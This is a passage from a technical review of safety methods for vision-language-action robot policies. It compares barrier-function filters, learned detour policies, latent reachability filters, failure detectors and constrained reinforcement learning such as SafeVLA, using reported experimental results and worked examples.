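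Engineers can write a joint limit as an inequality, but other restrictions are harder to express. The method in *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026) only needs to be told whether an action is permitted. Other researchers learn the barrier function from camera images.

### A learned detour

Avoiding an obstacle may take the gripper so far from the VLA's intended path that the remaining actions no longer make sense. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu et al., 2026) therefore leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a second, much smaller policy to follow the VLA's path while avoiding obstacles. This policy receives the VLA's action chunk as a path for the gripper, along with the arm's joint positions and each obstacle's position and size. In every control cycle, it outputs the action that the robot carries out.

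The small policy learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward includes points for completing the task, a penalty for collisions, and a bonus for staying near the VLA's path. The bonus is e^(−kd), where d is the gripper's distance from the nearest upcoming stretch of the path and k sets how quickly the bonus shrinks with distance. It doesn't depend on when the gripper gets there, so the policy can wait for a moving obstacle to pass without losing the bonus. When Zou and colleagues instead rewarded the policy for matching the VLA's action at each moment, average success on one task fell from 63 to 30 percent.

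Training takes roughly 80 million steps, all in simulation, so early mistakes don't damage any hardware. It starts without obstacles, then adds static ones, then moving ones.

In simulated tests with three tasks and both kinds of obstacle, VLA-Stem achieved 52.8 percent safe success, compared with 23.7 percent for the best baseline, an AEGIS-type filter. Both received the true obstacle positions, so perception does not explain the gap. Their collision rates were closer, averaging 21 percent for VLA-Stem and 29 percent for the filter. The filter collided slightly less often than VLA-Stem when the task was to pick up a cube near moving obstacles. Most of VLA-Stem's advantage therefore comes from finishing the task after a detour.

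VLA-Stem also lacks a hard constraint. Its training penalises collisions, but no barrier condition limits its outputs. A developer could add a hard constraint by putting a barrier filter after the model, but the robot would probably complete fewer tasks.

Zou and colleagues transferred the policy to a real UR7e arm without further training and ran 15 trials for each task and setting. With static and moving obstacles, collisions fell from 73–100 percent of trials to 20–40 percent, and task success rose from at most 20 percent to 47–60 percent. A camera located the obstacles by AprilTags, printed markers similar to QR codes, so this setup would not locate a person's unmarked hand.

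### Tests with people

| Source | Obstacles in simulation | Test on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Static | Obstacles on a table, video only |
| Park and colleagues | Static and moving | None |
| Agarwal | Static and moving | Object carried by hand, 16 filtered runs |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Static | Clutter, a ball and a person, no rates |
| English and colleagues | Static | None |
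| *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching* | None reported | Preset plane and sphere, over 150 trials |
| Ma and colleagues | None, joint limits only | Joint limits and a corridor, 10 runs |
| Zou and colleagues | Static and moving | Static and moving objects with markers, 15 trials per setting |

Only Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter with a person as an obstacle. Two laser scanners and two stereo cameras monitored a Franka FR3 arm as it put a banana in a bowl twice, while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The lowest value of h on any part of the arm stayed above zero. This is encouraging, but it is one demonstration, and the paper doesn't report how fast the person moved. The map of occupied space updated 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 0.8 metres per second would travel 2 centimetres between updates. Wilkinson and colleagues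 add that an obstacle could move too fast for the arm's motors to keep the arm clear of it, in which case no action would satisfy the barrier condition.

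## What does a safety filter assume, and what does it cost the task?

An obstacle that moves too fast for the motors is one of several situations that a filter's guarantee doesn't cover. Hu and colleagues prove that AEGIS keeps the gripper off the obstacle, but their theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid encloses the whole of its object. In general, a barrier filter guarantees that no collision occurs if the robot starts in the safe set and five premises hold:

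- **Detection.** The system has found every obstacle that the robot could hit.
- **Shape.** The model of each obstacle contains the whole obstacle, and the model of the robot contains every part that could hit it, including anything in the gripper.
- **Timing.** The positions are current, or the safety margin is large enough to cover their error.
- **Feasibility.** At every moment, some action within the motors' limits satisfies all the constraints at once.
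- **Tracking.** The arm carries out the corrected action as the motion model predicts.

### Parts and objects that the filter leaves out

Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *WBAG*, measured how much an incomplete model matters. They ran π0.5 on SafeLIBERO and counted a run as unsafe if any object the task didn't require touching moved more than a centimetre.

| What the filter protected | Runs without a displaced object (%) | Safe success (%) |
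|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 19 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, against one obstacle | 73 | 56 |
| Gripper ellipsoid, against all objects | 83 | 46 |
| Gripper and held object, against all objects | 68 | 47 |
| Whole arm, against all objects | 78 | 46 |
| Whole arm and held object, against all objects | 97 | 59 |

The last three rows use close-fitting shapes. The ellipsoid fits more loosely, which probably explains why it prevented more collisions than the close-fitting gripper shape. With AEGIS, an upper part of the arm hit an obstacle in one example. In another, the robot picked up the wrong object because the filter covered only the designated obstacle.

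A filter also has to ignore the objects that the robot is supposed to touch. In these tests, the simulator identified those objects. On a real robot, a filter would block the task if it mistook the target for an obstacle, and it wouldn't prevent a collision with an obstacle it mistook for the target. Wilkinson and colleagues saw a related failure, in which the VLA kept trying to pick up an object that the filter was keeping it away from.

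A safety guarantee can also fail during grasping, because the held object becomes part of the robot when the gripper closes and may already be too close to its neighbours. Zhen and colleagues therefore exclude the moment of grasping from their guarantee. An object resting on the table, for example, starts outside the safe set, and the barrier condition can only move it back toward safety. If the object later slips in the gripper, the filter protects the wrong region of space.

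### Outdated positions

Agarwal notes that a filter is only as up to date as its estimate of the hazard. If the estimated clearance can be wrong by e, the filter needs a margin of at least e. An obstacle moving at speed v, last seen T seconds ago, can add vT to that error. A hand moving at 0.8 metres per second would cross the 5-centimetre margin from the wine glass example in 63 milliseconds. The filter from Zhen and colleagues has a 1-centimetre margin and takes 27 milliseconds per step, during which the hand would move about 2 centimetres. It maps obstacles only at the start of a run, which was enough for its tests because the obstacles stood still.

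An obstacle may also be hidden until it is too close. Suppose the hand appears from behind a box, 20 centimetres from an arm that is moving toward it at 0.3 metres per second. With the earlier reaction time of 0.15 seconds and braking rate of 2.5 metres per second squared, they would need to be 28 centimetres apart for the arm to stop in time. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) treats such cases as a limit on the sensors and the robot's speed, because no choice of h can replace missing information. The robot has to slow down near places it can't see into, or it needs another camera.

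### Braking limits and conflicting constraints

The wine glass calculation assumed that the arm can change speed instantly. With AEGIS's α(h) = 10h, the filter lets an arm approach at 0.8 metres per second until h is 8 centimetres. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared then takes 12.8 centimetres, so the arm overshoots the edge of the safe set by almost 5 centimetres. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm has 2 centimetres to stop in and needs 0.8. A filter tuned on a slow robot may therefore fail on a faster one. With α(h) = 2h, the fast arm would start slowing at 40 centimetres and have plenty of room to stop.

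Two constraints can also contradict each other. Suppose hands approach the gripper from the left and right at 0.3 metres per second, with h at 10 centimetres for each and α(h) = 2h. The left hand's constraint requires the gripper to move right at 0.1 metres per second or more, and the right hand's requires it to move left at least that fast, so the quadratic program has no solution.

Zhen and colleagues avoid this by adding a slack variable δ ≥ 0, which relaxes the condition to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ −δ. The program's objective includes a large penalty on δ, so it uses slack only when it has to. The program can then keep producing actions when constraints conflict, but those actions may allow a collision, and the paper's guarantee applies only when δ = 0.

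Even a good correction fails if the arm doesn't carry it out. Wilkinson and colleagues found that contact with an object disturbed the simulated arm's motion enough to break the assumption that it follows commanded velocities. The resulting error could push the arm further into the object.

### Freezing in place

A filter can also satisfy every constraint and still stop the robot permanently, as when the gripper stalls in front of the wine glass. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) proves that programs combining a goal with a barrier can create stable stopping points away from the goal, even in simple systems. Because these points are stable, the robot returns to them after a small push.

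*No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) describes a related problem with hollow obstacles, where a robot may circle near the edge without getting away. It also notes that robots may stop early because the program has no solution within the motors' limits. Wilkinson and colleagues saw VLAs fail when the robot was holding something and needed a long detour, while the VLA's short-term goal remained unsafe. An arm on a fixed base is usually harmless when it freezes, but it doesn't finish the task.

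### Why a corrected robot gets lost

A robot that gets around the obstacle may still fail afterwards. Huang and colleagues tested this on two tasks, putting a sponge in a basket and closing a drawer, by adding an AEGIS-type filter to the two VLAs that had hit a blocking obstacle in every run. For each task, they compared three sets of 200 demonstrations, each including the same 50 ordinary ones.

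The first set contained only ordinary, direct motions. The second added 150 demonstrations along curved or sideways paths with no obstacle in the way. In the third, the added demonstrations went over, left or right of a blocking obstacle. The table gives the safe success rate over 20 runs per cell.

| Demonstrations | Filter | Sponge, π0.5 | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 | Drawer, π0.5 | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 |
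|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Around obstacles | Yes | 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The filtered policies never collided, though 20 runs per condition are too few to rule out occasional collisions. With ordinary demonstrations, the filter also reduced π0.5's task completion, counting runs with collisions, from 30 to 5 percent for the sponge and from 45 to 5 percent for the drawer. GR00T N1.5 dropped from 70 to 40 percent on the drawer but completed one more sponge run with the filter than without it.

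Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to states missing from the training data. The filter pushes the gripper up or sideways to a position that no demonstration reached. The cameras then record unfamiliar views, the VLA outputs unreliable actions, and those actions can take the robot even further from the demonstrated states.

Their mathematical argument compares the states in the demonstrations with those a filtered robot visits. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_ν the distribution in the added ones, and p_S the distribution under the filter. If a fraction β of the data is new, the distance D between the combined data and the filtered states satisfies

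D ≤ (1 − β)·TV(p₀, p_S) + β·TV(p_ν, p_S),

where TV, the total variation distance, adds up how much two distributions differ at each state. If the added demonstrations lie closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones do, mixing them in brings the training data closer too. But the argument assumes that they lie closer, and it doesn't prove that closer data means more completed tasks. That evidence has to come from the robot.

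The experiments support the explanation well. With only 50 added demonstrations instead of 150, the two varied sets gave π0.5 safe success rates of 60 and 50 percent on the sponge task, compared with 5 percent for ordinary demonstrations, so variety mattered more than quantity. The benefit also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 sponge demonstrations that went around obstacles and 100 ordinary drawer demonstrations, π0.5 safely closed the drawer in 65 percent of runs.

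Huang and colleagues also changed the obstacles' size, type and location. In every such test, both varied sets of demonstrations gave a safe success rate at least 20 percentage points higher than the ordinary set. When two obstacles blocked the sponge's path, the ordinary set gave 0 percent safe success, and when an unfamiliar gooseneck-shaped object blocked the drawer's path, it gave 5 percent. Both varied sets gave at least 55 percent in each of these two tests.

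The varied data can't replace the filter, because π0.5 trained on that data still collided in at least a fifth of sponge runs without the filter. However, the policies trained on varied data often avoided the obstacle on their own, so some of their higher success may come from needing fewer corrections rather than from recovering better after them.

### How filtering can also help the task

AEGIS raised average task success in simulation, but a filter can still cause a run to fail when its detour leaves the VLA somewhere unfamiliar. The average effect depends on whether this happens more often than the filter prevents a collision that would have ruined the task.

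In half of SafeLIBERO's scenarios, the obstacle is near the target, where knocking it over can easily spoil the task. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the obstacle always blocked the path, so avoiding it required a detour in every run, but the unfiltered robot could often hit it and still finish. Their ordinary demonstrations also covered little besides the direct route.

On SafeLIBERO, a safety filter can either raise or lower task success. With rotation allowed, Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS lowered success on the longest tasks from 54.3 to 46.3 percent, even though average success over all tasks rose. They saw the filter lift the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, and the policy sometimes behaved erratically afterward. When Wilkinson and colleagues re-ran AEGIS, success on those long tasks rose from 39.5 to 45.0 percent, so the size and direction of the effect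 also depend on the test set-up.

On tasks that vary the object to pick up, the paper's own filter lowered the success rate from 49.5 to 39.0 percent but raised the safe success rate from 20.8 to 38.2 percent. Many of the lost successes had involved a collision.

### Braking along the intended path

Another way to keep the robot in familiar states is to change its speed but not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) does this with a filter called PACS. It turns each action chunk into a smooth trajectory, then checks up to 1,000 times a second whether the robot can take another small step and still brake safely along the same path.

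The check uses reachable sets, which contain every place the robot or a person could occupy during that time. The calculation allows for the person's maximum speed and acceleration, measurement error and sensor delay. If the sets don't overlap while the arm is moving, the robot takes the step. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking motion that passed the check. The robot therefore always has a verified way to stop, if it starts with one and the assumed limits are correct. For tasks that require contact, the filter can instead limit the arm's kinetic energy.

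The policies receive images and joint angles but not joint speeds, so a slow arm on its usual path looks much like a fast one, and slowing down creates no unfamiliar input.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka FR3 with three tasks: sorting blocks while a person took some away, taking a block from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. They used a printed face for the measured feeding runs and tried the task separately with a real person. A diffusion policy, which also generates actions from random numbers but isn't a general-purpose VLA, performed all three tasks, while SmolVLA, a small VLA, performed only the handover.

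Over four combinations of policy and task, with 30 runs each, average success was 79 percent without the filter and 80 percent with it. Every unfiltered run broke a safety constraint, and no filtered run did. A run broke a constraint if the person could have reached the arm while it was moving too fast or with too much energy, even if the robot didn't hit anyone.

On the sorting task, the policy succeeded 43 percent of the time with a control barrier function and 80 percent with PACS. The barrier function often pushed the arm out of the region covered by the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover. The gap was larger in simulation, where success averaged 4 percent with the barrier function and 69 to 72 percent with PACS. The safety braking itself barely lowered success, but the software it needs to convert the policy's hand movements into joint movements had already lowered it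 from 91 to 70 percent.

PACS works well when the person soon moves away. If a box stays on the path, the robot stops in front of it and waits. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and left replanning around stationary ones to future work. In Huang and colleagues' tests, where the obstacle never moved out of the way, a robot that only braked would have avoided collisions but completed no tasks. A developer could have the robot brake for people and steer around stationary objects, but the VLA would then need demonstrations that cover those detours.

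## Can a robot learn which situations are unsafe?

A filter that steers around an obstacle or brakes in front of it has to calculate a distance. Many household accidents involve no such distance. Coffee overflows when the robot pours too fast, a stack of plates topples when it pulls out the wrong one, and a tomato splits when the gripper closes too hard. Anyone can recognise these accidents in a photograph, but writing an h(x) for them is very hard. Researchers therefore train networks to recognise unsafe situations from camera images or from the VLA's internal calculations.

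### States that are already lost

To prevent a spill, a robot has to recognise the danger before the spill happens. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies the states from which no action can prevent a failure.

Suppose a cart rolls toward a wall at 1 metre per second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) = 0.25 metres to stop. When it is 0.2 metres from the wall, it hasn't hit anything yet, but it will hit the wall at about 0.45 metres per second even if it brakes fully.

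Engineers start from a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states. For the cart, ℓ is the distance to the wall, and is negative beyond it. The reachability value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from state s onward if it always takes the best action. For the approaching cart, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, v²/(2a). At 0.2 metres, V is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the cart will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately. At 0.3 metres, V is 0.05, so the cart can still stop if it starts braking within 50 milliseconds.

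V obeys a simple rule:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))},

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. A state's value is its own margin or the value of the best state the robot can reach next, whichever is lower. Because the calculation includes the motors' limits, the robot has at least one action that keeps it safe in every state with V ≥ 0, provided that the model f is correct.

A computer can solve this exactly on a grid when the state consists of two or three numbers. With 100 grid points per number, a three-number state needs a million cells. An arm with seven joint angles and seven joint speeds would need 10²⁸. For such robots, researchers use reinforcement learning to approximate V, updating it again and again with the rule above. But *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that these updates are not a contraction, the property that would make them settle on a single answer. The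 usual remedy adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a))}

The discount makes lost states look safer than they are. If the cart's best next state has a value of −0.05, γ = 0.9 gives the present state a value of −0.025, which has the correct sign. With γ = 0.7, the value is +0.025, so the lost state appears safe. Raising γ toward 1 during training can reduce this problem. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), for example, raised it from 0.85 to 0.9999 in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different update that converges without changing what the sign of V means.

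### A filter that learns from images

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) applied this method to a Franka arm that had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. Their latent safety filter leaves the policy unchanged, unlike ShieldVLA, which uses reachability during training.

The filter's first part is a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's pose into a latent state z, a long list of numbers. A second network predicts the next z from the current one and the robot's action. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings. The arm moved at random in 1,000, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled sweets on the table in the other 150.

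People then labelled the images that showed a spill, and a small classifier learned from these labels to calculate the margin ℓ(z). To learn V, the program starts from a recorded image and uses the world model to predict the results of various actions. Researchers call this learning in imagination, and it causes no further spills. The same training produces a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest V.

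When the robot is running, the program predicts the next z for each action that the policy proposes, 15 times a second. If V at that z is above 0.3, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback action. In theory the threshold could be zero, but a higher one leaves room for errors and delays.

A simulated task shows what V adds to the classifier. The arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recording of 28 steps, V was negative by step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at the end, after they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter cut the share of runs with a toppled block from 36 to 20 percent and raised safe success from 64 to 80 percent. An alternative filter that estimated the risk of a violation had a toppled block in 22 percent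 of runs at its strictest setting, but left 70 percent unfinished.

For the hardware test, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy. It learned from demonstrations in which the bag was lifted by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag and no filter, this policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and in 3 of those only one Skittle fell out. A good policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs, with or without the filter. The samples are small, but the bad policy's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

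The filter also worked with green and purple Skittles bags and on a black tablecloth, none of which were in its training data. It failed with M&M's bags, which are stiffer. With one M&M's bag, it began to override the motion before the spill but couldn't prevent it. The researchers suspect that the encoder can handle a new appearance but the world model cannot predict how a stiffer bag moves. If so, an object that looks familiar but moves differently might be more dangerous than one that only looks unfamiliar.

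A filter may also fail on a different robot, because the same hand movement can be safe for one arm but drive another's elbow into a shelf. *CrossSafe* (2026) trains one latent filter for five two-armed robots by including each robot's shape and joints in the filter's input.

### Correcting actions earlier and more gently

The Skittles filter switches from the policy's action to the fallback at the last moment, which can interrupt the task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use V as a barrier function instead. Their filter, LatentCBF, makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition for discrete steps, now applied to V:

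V(z′) ≥ c·V(z),

where z′ is the next latent state and c is a constant. With c = 0.85, V may lose at most 15 percent of its value in one step.

This did not work with the original V. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same margin to every safe state, and the margin then drops abruptly at the failure. The resulting V is almost flat, so its values don't distinguish a slightly risky action from a very safe one until it is too late. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps the margin's slope moderate between safe and failed examples and needs no extra labels.

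The earlier method learned V mostly from cautious actions, so its estimates were poor for the actions a task requires. The new method takes half of its training data from a policy that attempts the task. Without that data, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20 percent of trials in one test. The filter compares 7,600 possible actions in about 10 milliseconds.

The table shows the results for a policy that had learned both safe and unsafe ways to lift the bag, with 60 runs per row.

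| Filter | Spilled (%) | Never lifted the bag (%) | Lifted without spilling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 | 38 |
| Switch to fallback | 0 | 62 | 38 |
| LatentCBF | 0 | 20 | 80 |

The switching filter prevented spills by stopping the robot from completing the lift. LatentCBF also prevented spills, and the robot completed twice as many tasks with it. All of its remaining stalls came from one of the three starting positions, where the filter sometimes pushed the policy into states missing from its training data. Geometric filters have the same problem. LatentCBF has no formal guarantee, and sixty runs without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5 percent. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, likewise describes latent filters as valuable protection in practice but without strict guarantees.

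### What if the data contains no failures?

A boundary learned from data is least reliable where examples of failure are missing, and the worst failures have the fewest examples. Researchers can record a robot spilling 150 bags of sweets, but they can't collect comparable data on crushed hands. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the model's training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

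The world model's errors can also make unsafe situations look safe. In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, a car drove toward a forbidden region that it never entered in the training data. Once the predicted path crossed into the region, the world model's next image showed the car somewhere safe. A V learned from such predictions would let the car enter the region.

Their filter, UNISafe, treats ignorance as a kind of failure. Several small networks each predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where they had plenty of training data and to disagree elsewhere. If u is a measure of their disagreement, the new margin is

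min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is a threshold and κ a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if u exceeds ε. Reachability then keeps the robot away from both, including states from which it could no longer avoid them.

To set ε, the researchers used conformal prediction, a statistical method that derives a threshold from examples held out of training. For a Jenga task, they held out 30 recordings and found, for each one, the level that 90 percent of its disagreement values stayed below. They set ε to the 28th smallest of these 30 levels. If a new recording comes from the same distribution as those 30, there is at least a 90 percent chance that at least 90 percent of its steps have disagreement values below ε. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but not missed dangers, because the 30 recordings contain no examples of unfamiliar situations.

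Seo and colleagues tested the objection with a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, where they could calculate the true V. Every training set included the same number of drives that never entered a lost state, 1,000, plus a varying number of random drives, some of which entered one. Balanced accuracy averages the percentage of safe states and the percentage of unsafe states that the filter classifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

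| Random drives added | Balanced accuracy without uncertainty (%) | With uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 84 |
| 10 | 79 | 93 |
| 50 | 84 | 93 |
| 100 | 75 | 92 |
| 500 | 97 | 97 |

Without any unsafe examples, the ordinary filter was no better than guessing, so the objection is correct about such filters. Accounting for uncertainty recovered most of the lost performance. But the test suited this method because the 1,000 safe drives covered the area right up to the edge of the unsafe region, so most unfamiliar states there were also unsafe. Outside the mapped area, where unfamiliar states were harmless, the researchers switched off the uncertainty penalty by hand to keep the filter from being too cautious. A robot in a home often encounters unfamiliar but harmless situations, and nobody can mark them all in advance.

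In a hardware test, a Franka arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower. The training data had 720 recordings, including 90 in which the tower collapsed. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. It fell in 82 percent of replays with the ordinary latent filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe. However, UNISafe had been trained on many collapses of the same tower, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar accidents.

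In a simulated block-pulling task with an imitation-trained policy, UNISafe cut failures from 44 to 15 percent of runs, but its extra caution raised unfinished runs from 4 to 28 percent. The researchers also describe a rule for halting the robot and requesting help when even the fallback action leads to high disagreement, though halting is less helpful when the robot is halfway through a task such as pouring.

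The networks learned from the same data and can share an error, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore compares the world model's predictions with what the robot then observes. As the prediction errors grow, the filter considers a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest V among them. This helps when errors build up gradually, but less when the first wrong prediction causes the accident.

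Uncertainty estimates also can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, and the filter must then treat them alike. For example, if an encoder ignores the level of coffee in a cup, a half-full cup and one about to overflow have the same latent state, so the filter must either stop both pours or allow both. More labels would help only if they also changed the encoder.

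### Alarms from inside the VLA

A failure detector raises an alarm so that the robot can stop or a person can take over, but it doesn't correct actions itself. *SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that reads the VLA's hidden features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. A small network converts these features into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs of many tasks, with one label per run, and adds less than a millisecond to each VLA query.

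The alarm threshold changes during a run because scores normally rise and fall as a task proceeds. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of successful runs. If the developers choose a false-alarm rate of 15 percent, at most 15 percent of successful runs should cross the threshold at any point. That rate is still high for a working robot, since 200 successful tasks a day could bring 30 needless stops.

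The promised false-alarm rate also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. When the researchers calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, false alarms stayed near the chosen rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three.

The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks on a real Franka arm controlled by π0-FAST, a variant of π0. They measured the detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it scores a failed run higher than a successful one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best version of the detector reached 87 percent on tasks from its training data. On new tasks it reached 64 percent, only moderately better than guessing, though the ability to attempt new tasks is a VLA's main attraction.

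Warning times varied. In one simulated benchmark, the detector flagged 40 percent of the failures right after the first time step, probably because some starting scenes were already difficult for the VLA. In two examples on the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point is early enough to save a stalled task but too late to prevent a dropped knife. The paper gives average detection time as a fraction of the run rather than in seconds, so readers can't compare it with a stopping distance.

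Several detectors from 2026 address these weaknesses. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with extra objects, clutter and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. On a real arm, this raised the F1 score, averaged over nine threshold settings, from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. However, a detector that always raised the alarm would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because more than half of the test runs failed. The π0 detector scored below this baseline even with the added data, so it was still far from dependable.

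Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, attribute badly timed alarms to the training labels. If a robot works normally for 20 seconds and then drops a cup, SAFE's training labels all 20 seconds as failure. Their detector first learns from warning signs in the action chunks, such as consecutive chunks that contradict each other, near-zero movement or very large movements. People then label individual moments, but only in the runs where the detector is least certain. This improved both failure detection and the timing of alarms with three VLAs in simulation.

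*Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses no failure data. It estimates task progress from the VLA's features and raises an alarm when that progress differs from what it would expect based on successful demonstrations. It detected failures as well as SAFE or better. *ReAP* (2026) predicts the effect of the next action and scores its risk before the robot carries it out, which could give an earlier warning than waiting for a mistake to appear on camera.

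Most of these detectors learn to predict whether the robot will complete its task, not whether it will hurt someone. Like the task rewards described earlier, SAFE's labels leave out collisions that don't make the task fail. Developers could label collisions instead, but the detector would then have too few examples of serious collisions to learn from, as with the latent filters.

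## Can safety constraints be trained into the policy?

Filters and alarms leave the policy unchanged, so it may propose the same dangerous action each time the robot is in the same situation. Constrained training changes the policy so that it proposes fewer dangerous actions, and requires no extra sensors or computing while the robot is operating.

### A budget for violations

Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At every step, the robot receives a reward r and also a cost c, for example 1 if it hits something and 0 otherwise. The policy π should collect as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost within a budget b:

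maximise J_r(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] ≤ b

Developers therefore choose how many violations they will accept, instead of guessing how many points each violation should deduct from the reward. The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which combines both parts in one expression:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

Training changes the policy to raise this value. The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is a penalty per unit of cost that the program adjusts after each batch of runs:

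λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − b)),

where α is a step size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, applied this method to a VLA. They started λ at 0.001 and set α to 0.035. For a navigation task, their budget was about 2.32 violations per run. The table applies these settings to four invented batches.

| Batch | Average cost per run | λ after the batch | Weight on reducing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
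| 1 | 12 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 2 | 8 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0.58 | 37% |

In the first batch, the cost exceeds the budget of 2.32 by 9.68, so λ rises by 0.035 × 9.68, or 0.34. It keeps rising until the cost drops below the budget. The last column is λ/(1 + λ), the weight each policy update gives to reducing cost; the rest goes to increasing the reward.

Because λ adds up past violations, it reacts late, and the cost can swing above and below the budget. The PID-Lagrangian variant, which *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) lists among the main methods, also responds to the latest cost and its trend. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the cost was about the same for navigating and fetching but rose from 0.37 to 2.27 for picking up objects.

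### What an average allows

A budget of 2.32 violations per run limits only the average. A robot that commits no violations in 99 runs and 232 in the hundredth still averages 2.32. SafeVLA also counts every violation as 1, so bumping a wall counts as much as knocking a knife off a table.

Even if developers gave serious accidents a higher cost, the policy could still cause some without exceeding its budget. If an injury cost 1,000, the same budget would allow one injury in about 430 runs, which a robot doing 50 tasks a day would complete in nine days. A budget of zero would formally forbid every violation, but λ could then never fall, so each violation would make the policy more cautious, until the robot might hardly move.

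Another option is to limit conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. In the example, the worst 1 percent of runs have an average cost of 232, so the policy would exceed a budget of 2.32 on this measure. Zhang and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

### Provoking accidents in simulated houses

A policy can only learn to avoid violations that occur during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined five kinds of hazard and built a simulated benchmark, Safety-CHORES, in which a mobile robot with an arm often meets them:

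- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck in a tight space or keeps colliding there.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but no longer has in view.
- **Fragile collections:** while handling one object, it damages others nearby.
- **Critical points:** it knocks down something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something it should always avoid, such as a hot stove.

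A short program checks for each hazard. To find critical points, for example, it gives every object a tiny push in the simulator, marks the ones that move too far as unstable, and puts everything back. If the robot later disturbs a marked object, the cost is 1.

The robot trained in a collection of 150,000 computer-generated houses, filled from a library of 800,000 objects. When the researchers instead trained it in single rooms without the five hazards, the average cost in navigation tests rose from 1.9 to 5.0, and success fell from 86.5 to 64.5 percent.

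Training started from SPOC, a VLA that had learned by imitation and chooses among 20 actions, such as turning the base by 6 degrees or moving the arm by 2 centimetres. In an example on the *SafeVLA* project page, a robot without safety training was told to find and hold a bowl. It pushed a cooler across the floor, scattered billiard balls and repeatedly hit a drawer with its arm, but still completed the task.

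SafeVLA then trained for 15 to 25 million simulated steps. The table compares it with FLaRe, which fine-tunes a VLA on task reward alone, and with a version of FLaRe that deducts violations from the reward. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run.

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82% / 12.4 | 75% / 4.8 | 87% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91% / 7.1 | 92% / 7.5 | 93% / 0.4 |
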